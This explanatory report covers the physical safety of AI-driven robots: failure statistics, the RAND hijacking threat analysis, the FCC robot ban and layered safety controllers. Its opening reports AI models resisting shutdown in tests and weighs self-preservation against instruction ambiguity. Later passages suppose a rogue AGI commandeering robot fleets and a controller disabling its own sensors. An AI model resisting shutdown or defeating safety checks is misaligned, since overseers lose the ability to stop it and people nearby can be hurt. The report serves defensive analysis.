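This behaviour also has a less alarming explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looks at an earlier software test by Palisade, in which shutting down would stop a model from finishing a set of maths problems. The model had two conflicting instructions and wasn't told which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of runs when it was told in advance to comply with a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, and still did so every time when the researchers added that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models did the same over 500 runs each. All three models also complied when the shutdown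 came after the maths was finished. The researchers conclude that the test is evidence of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, and is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained when the Google DeepMind team ran those instructions in its own version of the test. In simulated tests of the robot dog, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. To a safety engineer, 1,000 successes in a row would also be limited evidence, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot told to stop ten times a day would ignore about 11 commands a year.

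A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to the explanation, arguing that a capable AI will tend to work out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction suppresses only one instance of such reasoning at a time. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrower account, in which the model was following its instructions and shutdown happened to interfere. Both agree that the model reasoned from its task to the conclusion that it should keep running. They disagree about how common that reasoning will become as models improve, and a test on models that their developers have since replaced can't settle it.

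For a home robot, though, ambiguity alone can be dangerous, because people often give conflicting instructions. A parent might say "don't let the kids switch you off while the soup's on", and ten minutes later a grandmother who smells burning presses the button. A robot that blocks her hand because it has misread the parent is as dangerous as one that blocks it to avoid being shut down. The right remedy depends on the cause, since better instructions would help a great deal with the first robot and perhaps little with the second. Barez prefers protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right.

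Blame is also harder to assign when a robot's decision causes the harm. When a relay sticks, an investigator can trace the fault to a part and its maker. Barez asks whether responsibility for a robot's harmful decision lies with the user who spoke the command, the company that built the body or the one that trained the model. He writes that product liability and consumer law seem to apply, but that nobody has tested them on such cases.

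### Why the failure rates stop multiplying

Engineers put one safety layer behind another because, if the layers fail independently, both are much less likely to fail together than either is alone. Suppose the home robot also has a rubber bumper that cuts power to the wheels when it touches something. The scanner and the bumper each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when someone needs the protection. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A robot that meets ten demands a day would take about 270 years to meet a million.

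The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one layer tells you nothing about the other. Suppose instead that 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a loose connector that feeds the scanner and the bumper. The chance that both fail is then the shared part plus the independent part:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

That is about one joint failure in 10,000 demands, a hundred times worse than before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so better components help less than an engineer might expect. If each layer became ten times more reliable but still shared 10% of its failures, the joint risk would fall about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the layers were independent. Adding a third layer on the same connector would barely reduce the risk.

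Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure. ISO 13849-1 requires designers who rely on two channels to take precautions against it, for example by separating the wiring or using different technologies. These precautions work against heat, damp and loose connectors, which don't respond to what the designer has done.

Now suppose the shared cause is a blind spot. The scanner and the bumper both cover only the front, and the robot backs towards somebody once in 10,000 demands. The calculation above still holds, and the manufacturer might reasonably accept the result. Then an update installs a controller that has learned to reverse down hallways because it gets through faster. Both layers now fail on every demand in a hallway. No component has become less reliable, and the test records for the scanner and the bumper are still accurate, but the robot now moves more often in the direction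 they don't cover.

| How the two layers' failures are related | Chance that both fail on a demand | For a robot with ten demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | About once in 270 years |
| 10% share a cause | About 1 in 10,000 | About once in 2.7 years |
| The controller or an attacker picks situations that defeat both | Up to 1 in 1 | Up to ten times a day |

An attacker can reach the last row even when the layers share no obvious blind spot. Suppose one situation in a million defeats both layers, and the attacker has a simulator of the robot that tries 100 random situations a second. A million tries would take under three hours and have a 63% chance of finding a situation that works. Three million would raise the chance to 95%. Once the attacker finds one, they can use it again and again. The one-in-a-million figure therefore measures how long the search takes, and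 is a poor guide to how often people will get hurt.

The designer can run the same search first and close the gaps it reveals. Whether the designer or the attacker finds a gap first depends on who has the better simulator and more time, and a more capable AI would help both. Some protections also leave no gap to find. For example, a motor that is too weak to crush a hand will be too weak in any situation the attacker chooses.

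The reliability of a sensor or a relay is still worth knowing, because parts still wear out when harm can also be deliberate. But multiplying these reliability figures together doesn't give the chance of harm from a controller, a user or an intruder who can choose when to act.

### Ten thousand robots with one fault

A performance level describes the safety function of a single machine. Once thousands of robots run the same software, how failures are spread across the fleet also matters a great deal, and a regulator can't determine that from a performance level.

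Suppose 10,000 robots work around the clock, and each has a dangerous fault on average once in a million hours, the borderline between levels c and d. The faults could be independent, or a single fault could affect all the robots at once, also once in a million hours on average.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robot failures a year | About 88 | About 88 |
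| Time between events, on average | About 4 days | About 114 years |
| Robots that fail in each event | 1 | 10,000 |

Both fleets have the same average failure rate, and every robot in either could carry the same grade. But in the independent fleet, two robots would fail within the same hour only about once in two years, and three only about once in 700 years. The chance that all 10,000 would fail in one particular hour is 1 in 10 to the power of 60,000. In the fleet with the shared fault, the chance that all 10,000 fail together is nearly 1% each year.

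If robots cause one injury every four days across a country, hospitals can treat the injured, and the manufacturer can learn from the first few cases and recall the robots. Ten thousand robots failing in the same hour would give no such warning. Because the robots share software, a single update can break or repair all of them. A manufacturer that finds a fault before the robots fail can fix it overnight.

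The rate of once in a million hours also loses its basis when an intruder causes the harm, because the intruder can wait to attack until the most robots are in use, or until a holiday when the manufacturer's security staff are at home.

Something close to the shared fault has already happened, though the robots were weak and the intruder meant no harm. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine talked to DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw up floor plans of strangers' homes. The OECD's *Security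 Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) adds that the flaw allowed unauthorised remote control. Azdoufal reported it, and DJI issued a fix.

A vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm, so the harm was to privacy. But the flaw was in how the servers checked ownership, and other kinds of robots could have the same flaw. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found that security varies greatly between makers and that some makers' flaws affect an entire fleet.

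So far, such flaws have mostly been confined to one company's products, but AI developers want their models to run robots from many companies. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada describes the goal as an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", and OpenAI and Nvidia are building robot models as well. If one model ran robots from twenty manufacturers, a hospital could no longer protect itself against a flaw in the model by buying from two of them, and it might not even know that both used the same model.

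### RAND's threat analysis

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of what a deliberate shared failure could lead to. It considers what might follow if AGI arrived in a world already full of robots. It compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat, meaning a trusted member of staff who secretly works for the other side, because the robot is already in the house or the refinery and nobody is surprised to see it there.

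They sort the possible harms by who is behind them and how bad they are:

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | One or a few assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
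| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The scenarios in the left-hand column need very little new technology. A person can already stalk someone with a drone, and using a hijacked robot would lower the attacker's risk of being injured or identified. Scenarios further to the right need more robots, more capable robots and better coordination. The most detailed is an attack with hijacked robots, vehicles and drones on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work there, and the attack would threaten a third of US container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues point out that recovery could be slow if robots had taken over much of the repair work, because there might be too few trained people left to do it.

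The table has no row for an AI that acts on its own initiative, but the text lists misaligned AGI and "a rogue AGI agent" among the possible attackers. Whether the attacker is an outsider or the robot's own controller may matter little to the people in the robot's way, but it matters a lot for prevention, because passwords and encrypted links keep out outsiders but don't stop a controller that already has access.

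Vermeer and colleagues raise the possibility that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Whether this is realistic depends on several things.

The first is what counts as a robot. Vermeer and colleagues' totals combine mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, most of which can do only a few things. A hijacked car is deadly but can't climb stairs, and they note that a hacked Roomba is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. Humanoids, which are closest to the kind of robot they worry about, still ship in the thousands or tens of thousands a year.

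The worst cases in the paper involve robots that have mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model, though nobody knows how much computing power that would take. An attacker could instead run the AI in a data centre and send commands to the robots, but would then depend on a connection that somebody could cut.

The attacker also has to reach many robots before anyone reacts. Azdoufal's experience suggests that this can be easy when a manufacturer has made a basic mistake, and AI that is good at finding software flaws would make it easier. Finally, the update has to get past anything else in the robot that can stop the motors. If the update can rewrite the code that limits speed and force, the new controller can use the robot's full strength, but it can use much less if those limits are in separate hardware that no update can reach.

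No one has shown all of these conditions together. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is. The right-hand side of their table is speculation, though the ingredients of that kind of attack exist separately. The left-hand side is much less speculative, because a single intruder could frighten a family through its own robot with only an ordinary security flaw and today's technology.

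RAND limits its argument by conceding that in most contexts the benefits of capable robots will probably outweigh the risks, and that existing good practice for machines that combine software with physical action could mitigate those risks if companies apply it properly. Having a server check which robot each owner's token belongs to is existing good practice, and it would have limited Azdoufal to his own vacuum cleaner. DJI has plenty of experience with connected machines, yet its servers didn't make that check. The concession is therefore more reassuring about what engineers know how to do than about whether companies will do it. RAND worries mainly about robots that combine mobility, dexterity and powerful onboard computing, and it bases its case for restricting designs early on them.

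### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

Governments have started to treat the hijacking of robots as a security matter. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes an interagency finding that hostile actors could use the data such robots collect to spy on Americans or to "remotely commandeer the robots". New models of the listed devices can't receive the authorisation they need to be sold in the United States.

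The definition covers far more than humanoids. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, it includes mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and run software that controls functions such as navigation. That software expressly includes AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fixed industrial arms and medical robots are exempt. A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in a US factory and American parts make up more than 65% of its component cost.

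The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that the ban also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It says the government supported its case by citing an incident in which someone gained access to thousands of robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. This looks like the DJI incident. If so, the figure is too high for American homes, because the 7,000 vacuums Azdoufal accessed were spread over 24 countries.

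Robots that already had authorisation are largely unaffected. Companies may keep making, importing and selling those models, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices*, but need a waiver to change the hardware. The FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Software is easier to change, because the FCC allows updates that protect consumers, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029 (Security Affairs, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

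This is awkward, because RAND fears that someone else could take control of robots through updates. But going without updates may be worse, because every flaw discovered in these robots would remain unfixed for as long as people used them. Regulators who want those flaws patched therefore have to keep trusting the company that sends the updates.

Manufacturers can also apply for an exemption. They must describe their ownership, supply chains and manufacturing, and submit a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* lists the first two exemptions, granted in September to Husqvarna, a Swedish mower company, and ANSCER, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Building mowers in the United States may make the supply chain easier to inspect, but a mower's stop function would be no harder to override.

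The requirement makes more sense as economic policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* acknowledges the economic side but calls the ban primarily a security measure. Chinese companies have the most to lose. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85%. Beijing "firmly opposed" the ban, according to CNA's *China accuses US of suppression over humanoid robot ban* (2026).

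China has since announced controls in the other direction. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that, from 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for certain legged robots and related items, which the commerce ministry says have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. A robot needs to meet only one of the thresholds, which include a weight of 80 kg with batteries and a top speed of 20 km/h (Global Times, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*). This part of the rules excludes one-legged and two-legged robots, unless they can be assembled into one of the controlled systems. But the rules on software and technology cover all legged robots, and they include operating systems, task decision-making and the coordination of robot swarms.

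The Chinese controls address what a foreign buyer might decide to do with a robot, and the American ban addresses what a foreign manufacturer or hacker might decide to do with one. Neither would catch a flaw in an American-made controller that ran 10,000 American-made robots.

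## Safety layers that limit motion, whatever the AI decides

An AI needs a robot's motors to carry out a harmful decision, whether the decision came from a flaw, a user or an intruder. Engineers can therefore put a second controller between the AI and the motors. This controller checks a few measurements, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person, and has no information about the robot's task. Computer scientists call this a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the robot and a simple one takes over when the robot reaches a limit.

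### How a simple controller overrules a complex one

On many robots the simple controller is a safety programmable logic controller (safety PLC), a small industrial computer built to run a short program very reliably. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's humanoid Digit has one that steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety functions meet performance level d.

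Many times a second, a safety PLC reads its sensors and compares the readings with limits that an engineer stored in it. The sensors might include a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest person and encoders that measure how fast each wheel is turning. Important measurements usually come from two sensors, and the PLC also compares their readings with each other, because a disagreement means that one is faulty. If everything is within limits, the PLC sends the motor drives a signal that allows them to run.

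The drives need that signal as well as the AI's command. If the PLC withdraws the signal, the motors lose their torque whatever the AI commands. The same happens if the PLC loses power or somebody cuts the wire, so most faults in this equipment stop the robot instead of leaving people unprotected. Digit sends such signals over a data network, using the FailSafe over EtherCAT protocol. Such protocols number each message and add a checksum, and the receiving device stops the machine if a message arrives late or damaged.

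An engineer can check a controller this simple thoroughly. If it has 20 on/off inputs, there are about a million combinations, and at 1,000 tests a second the engineer could try them all in 18 minutes, leaving aside timers. Nobody can test a VLA this way, because even a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

These advantages disappear if the simple controller relies on the complex one. If both run on the same computer, a demanding task can slow the AI and also delay the safety controller's stop. If both use the same camera, a pan that blocks its view of a toddler hides her from both. If both take the same software updates, an intruder who replaces the AI can also raise the speed limit from 1 m/s to 5 m/s. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity requirements for industrial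 robots where cybersecurity affects safety.

The two controllers can still exchange information, provided the AI can only make the limits stricter. For example, an AI that recognises a pan of hot oil could have the safety controller lower the robot's top speed. If the AI mistook cold water for oil, the robot would only move more slowly than necessary. If the AI could also raise the top speed, the limit would be only as reliable as the AI's judgement.

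### Three ways to stop

Machinery standards divide stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | An arm bolted to the floor | A walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | The brakes clamp and the arm halts abruptly | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on while the robot slows, then cut | The arm slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Can plant its feet or kneel before the power goes |
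| 2 | Stays on | The arm holds its position, ready to continue | Stands still, balancing |

Category 0 needs the least working equipment. Category 1 relies on the motors to slow the robot, so a safety controller commonly times the stop and cuts the power if it takes too long. In category 2 the motors stay powered beside a person, so the safety controller must keep checking that the robot stays still. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists this kind of monitored standstill among the requirements of ISO 10218-2:2025, along with speed limits and minimum separation distances. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that pressing the button always ends with the power off.

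Digit has a category 1 emergency stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

### How far away is far enough

Any stop takes time, and in that time both the robot and the person keep moving. Speed and separation monitoring deals with this by making the robot slow down or stop early enough to be at rest before a person could reach it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions. The required distance S is:

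S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + M

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from when a person comes into range until braking starts, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking, which is v_r T_s / 2 if it slows at a steady rate. M stands for the margins, which the standard lists separately, for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor responds and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

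The table shows this calculation for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the standard's default when the person's speed isn't measured, and a robot moving at 1 m/s that stops in 0.3 s. The robot's figures and the margins are illustrative. In the second column, a slow AI model has to process an image before the robot can react.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
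| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 m |
| The robot moves while it brakes | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 2.13 m |

The slower reaction nearly doubles the distance and almost quadruples the area that people must stay out of. In a kitchen 3 m across, a robot that needs 2.13 m of clearance would stand still most of the time. Gao and colleagues explain that the world keeps changing while a robot computes, so a target that was right when the computation began can be out of date when the robot acts on it. A walking person covers 0.8 m in half a second. The delay gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep large models out of the stopping function, even if the models are reliable.

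More than half of the total in the first column comes from the person's walking speed, which robot designers can't control. A child running at 3 m/s would raise that total to 1.65 m. A factory can assume that its trained staff will walk, but a home robot must allow for the larger distance.

A faster robot also needs more room. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, a fixed arm that can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence, had been certified at performance level d for all its safety features. The arm uses built-in range sensors to detect when something approaches and adjusts its speed. With the reaction and stopping times in the first column, it would need about 3.3 m of clearance at full speed, so slowing down early is very important. The source is the company's own press release, though it names the certifier, a subsidiary of the testing company SGS.

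Because the MR-1 stays in one place, it can treat anything that moves into range as a possible person. A robot that travels through a warehouse is always approaching walls, shelves and boxes, and would hardly move if it stopped for all of them. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot coming down an aisle must first recognise that a human is a human and "not a stone pillar". Conventional safety equipment can measure a distance, but recognising a person usually takes a neural network.

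### When the job involves contact

A robot that always keeps 1.09 m away from people can't hand anyone a cup or help a care home resident out of a chair. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said in 2025 that warehouse vehicles stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are meant to "go out and touch things in the world" (Tech Briefs (2025)). She distinguished cooperative safety, where people and robots share a space without touching the same things, from collaborative safety, where they may handle the same object at the same time. Agility is aiming for cooperative safety first.

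For closer work, engineers can let the robot touch people and limit how hard. This is power and force limiting, which uses the limits on contact that ISO/TS 15066 introduced. A simplified version of its calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. The peak force F in a brief knock is then:

F = v √(μk)

where v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the two masses that collide, with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. As an illustration, suppose an arm with 10 kg of moving mass bumps somebody's chest, with an effective body mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a limit of 280 N. Then μ is 8 kg, and the arm may move at up to 0.63 m/s. If an 80 kg robot walks into the same person with its whole weight, μ rises to about 27 kg and the top speed falls to 0.34 m/s, slower than a stroll.

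In this model, the force from the arm peaks about 28 milliseconds after contact. A safety controller that needs 100 milliseconds to react would cut the power after that peak, so the speed limit has to apply before contact. Stopping helps more when the robot traps someone against a wall and keeps pushing. But brakes that lock the arm could leave the person pinned, so the robot may need to back away before the power goes off.

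A weak robot may not need such demanding control equipment. ISO 10218-1:2025 has a class for industrial robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, whose control functions usually need only performance level b (IBF Solutions). For other robots, the old standard often required level d for every safety function, while the new one sets each function's level according to the risk in its application (SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*). That is sensible for an arm with a known job, but the designer of a general-purpose robot would have to choose a level for the most dangerous job it could do.

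### Correcting a command instead of blocking it

A robot that stops whenever someone walks past won't get much done. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

The engineer first writes a function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. The function must be positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The safe set is then every state with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the robot inside it, the filter accepts only commands for which

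dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number called the gain. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As the robot gets closer to the boundary, h must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5 m. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m away has h = 1 m and may approach at no more than 1 m/s. At 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m the robot can't come any closer.

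The filter then chooses the permitted command u closest to the AI's command u_AI by minimising ‖u − u_AI‖². If the robot is 1.5 m from the person and the AI commands an approach at 0.8 m/s, the filter changes nothing. If the AI commands 1.2 m/s towards the person and 0.6 m/s to the side, the filter reduces the approach to 1 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the robot still gets past on a slightly wider path. The calculation is the same whether the command came from a small VLA, an AGI or an intruder.

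The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.6 m/s when they are 1.5 m apart to satisfy the condition. If there is a wall behind the robot, no command can satisfy it, and the designer must have provided something else for the robot to do. The simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so for a heavy robot h needs to include the braking distance. A gain of 2 would let the robot approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 m away, but it would then have to brake four times as hard, which would be a poor choice for a robot carrying hot oil. An error of 20 cm in the measured distance moves the boundary by the same amount.

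The correction takes one line of arithmetic when there is one person and one limit. A humanoid has many limits at once, on its joints, its balance and every part of its body that might hit something. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, has 30 motors, and its motor controls run about 1,000 times a second, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). A filter for the whole body would have to solve an optimisation problem at roughly that rate, which requires more software than a safety PLC normally runs. A reasonable compromise is to run the filter on the ordinary control computer, where it prevents most emergencies, and have the PLC stop the robot if it exceeds a cruder limit. The performance level then depends on the PLC, and an error in the filter causes a delay more often than an injury.

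### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

All these methods fall back on a stop when something goes wrong, but cutting the power is not a safe last resort for a dynamically stable robot, which needs continuous control to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety equipment, explains that a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, leaves a walking humanoid unable to catch itself or lower itself to the ground. The fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Agility learned this when an earlier Digit fell after losing contact with a safety controller outside its body.

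The energy in a fall comes from the robot's own weight. A robot of mass m with its centre of mass at height H can release up to mgH, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an 80 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, that is 80 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 700 J. The energy released is slightly less, because the centre of mass comes to rest slightly above the floor. The same robot walking at 1.5 m/s has only 90 J of kinetic energy. InfoCity gives Digit 5's mass as 128.8 kg, and with its centre of mass at the same height it could release more than 1,100 J.

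A rough model of the fall treats the robot as a stiff rod 1.8 m long. If the rod starts out leaning by 5°, it takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top end lands at about 7 m/s. A real humanoid would crumple at the knees and hit the floor more slowly, but its head could still strike somebody nearly 1.8 m away. The first separation distance in the table above was only 1.09 m, and the formula behind it works only if a robot that has stopped stays where it is.

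A fixed arm will end up safe if its brakes hold, even if everything else fails, but a humanoid stays safe only while its battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balancing software all work. Universal Robots, which makes arms and so competes with humanoid makers, therefore argues that preventing a fall is a safety function and needs its own performance level. It notes that a falling robot of more than 30 kg can injure someone, and that an assessor might rate the severity as low only in a controlled place where people wear protective footwear and there are no children or stairs.

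In a home, the severity of injury would be high. If people are often near the robot and can't easily get out of the way, the chart in ISO 13849-1 leads to performance level e, which allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Engineers routinely meet that level with a relay and a brake, but meeting it with a balancing system is much harder, especially when a neural network trained in simulation does the balancing, as on many current humanoids. The simple controller would then depend on a learned one to stop the robot safely.

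Bivans proposes a layer of software between the AI and the emergency stop that takes account of the robot's balance and surroundings. It would slow, reroute or pause the robot long before a stop was necessary, which would mean fewer hard stops and falls. He also wants robots to exchange safety messages wirelessly with a controller for the whole site. But a layer that weighs floor friction, crowding and the robot's task is harder to test than one that compares two numbers, and a wireless link can fail, as Agility's experience shows. The arrangement is easier to defend if the robot can get itself into a stable position without an outside message.

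### A standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for robots that can fall, covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability that travel on the ground in an industrial environment. They can have any number of legs, wheels and arms. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea that the experts had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so they grouped robots by whether they can fall over when the power goes off. This group includes a two-wheeled balancing robot but not a humanoid torso on a stable four-wheeled base.

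More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. Franklin says the target for publication is about May 2028, 36 months after the project's approval, which she calls fast for a standard. It had reached committee draft by June 2026, so its requirements may still change, and it will not be available for robots sold before 2028.

According to DIN, the standard also doesn't cover explosive atmospheres, specific hygiene requirements or loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metals and acids. A two-legged robot that carries hot oil around a family kitchen would fall outside its scope because it works in a home, and quite possibly because of the oil too.

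### Digit kneels

Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, shows one way a humanoid can stop safely. When its sensors detect a person nearby, it can stand still to let them pass, step back, or lower itself to the ground. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as someone comes round a corner. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) likened this to cowering. Agility's chief technology officer said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

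Kneeling takes a moment, but it lowers Digit's centre of mass and puts more of its body on the floor, so the robot is less likely to fall and has less far to fall if it does. Once Digit is stable without help from its motors, a controller can cut the power as it would on a fixed arm.

The separation distance has to allow for that moment. Suppose the robot from the first column of the table still stops walking in 0.3 s, but needs one second (an invented figure) after its reaction time to get down on its knees. A person could walk 1.76 m in the 1.1 s it takes the robot to react and kneel, so the total distance rises from 1.09 m to 2.21 m. Kneeling also works best on a flat, clear floor, which a factory can provide more easily than a house with stairs and pets.

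The kneeling depends on detecting people, which Digit 5 does with AI. This AI is separate from the AI that chooses Digit's tasks, so a new task model needn't change how well the robot detects people. But using AI in the safety layer brings back some of the uncertainty that a safety PLC was meant to avoid. Agility says it wants to measure how well the detection works, identify why it fails and keep monitoring it on deployed robots. The company is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in functional safety.

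There is no experience yet to judge the result by, since the 65,000 hours that Digit robots have worked for customers come from earlier models, which had to stay behind barriers (Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026)). According to the same article, humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 will ship in 2027 with a separate pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop the robot by hand.

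### What NVIDIA claims for Halos

Digit 5's human detection runs on IGX Thor, a computer module from the chip company NVIDIA. The module is part of Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA launched in June 2026 (eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026)). All the claims here about how Halos works are NVIDIA's own.

NVIDIA says the module contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. More than 22,000 built-in mechanisms check the chip for faults. The company calls the island capable of safety integrity level 3, a grade on another scale that covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as performance level e. "Capable" means a designer could use the island to build a function of that grade, but the finished function's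 grade would still depend on its sensors, its wiring and the AI that detects people.

If the isolation works as described, Halos keeps a simple controller separate from a complex one within a single module, which saves space and money. But the two share hardware, so a buyer needs good evidence that heat, a voltage fault or a manufacturing defect can't disable both at once. NVIDIA requires a confidentiality agreement for access to its application note on using the system for safety.

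Halos can also use cameras mounted around a building. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift loading a trailer slows to a crawl because its own sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles. With Halos, AI software watches the loading area through the building's cameras. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is empty, the safety island mutes the forklift's own protection. It restores the protection when somebody walks in, or when a monitoring program detects that a light has failed or steam has covered a lens. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

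Factories have long muted light curtains to let pallets through, so muting a safety sensor isn't reckless in itself, but here the AI's output loosens a limit. While the forklift's scanner is muted, nothing backs up the cameras if they miss a person. The monitoring program helps when the image is poor, but it may not react when the image is sharp and well lit and a worker is standing behind a stack of boxes. NVIDIA writes that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension", but its announcement doesn't report how often the system misses people.

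Agility is using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, which more than 40 companies have joined, to check its software before final certification by an outside body. Shared, well-tested parts are probably better than each company's first attempt at a safety computer. But one undiscovered flaw in them could affect robots from many manufacturers, as with a shared AI model.

### What holds for any AI, and what the layer misses

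A limit holds for any AI if it depends on something the AI can't change, such as a weak motor. A speed cap of 1 m/s in a separate safety controller applies equally to a towel-folding model and to an AGI, except when the controller has a random fault. A minimum separation distance between the robot and people also works for both, as long as the sensors cover every direction the robot can move in and software updates can't change the stored limits.

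An AI controlling a robot with hands might hold a tray in front of the robot's own safety scanner or unplug a cable, by accident or because doing so finishes the job sooner. Many safety scanners already stop the machine if something covers their window, and a designer can put the wiring where the robot's hands can't reach. These precautions cost little if the designer plans for them early.

A guarantee that the robot will stay upright is weaker, because it depends on so much equipment continuing to work. If the AI also controls the legs, an update to the AI could change how often the robot falls, even if nobody has changed the safety controller. A new AI may also send the robot into crowded places, where it needs its protections more often.

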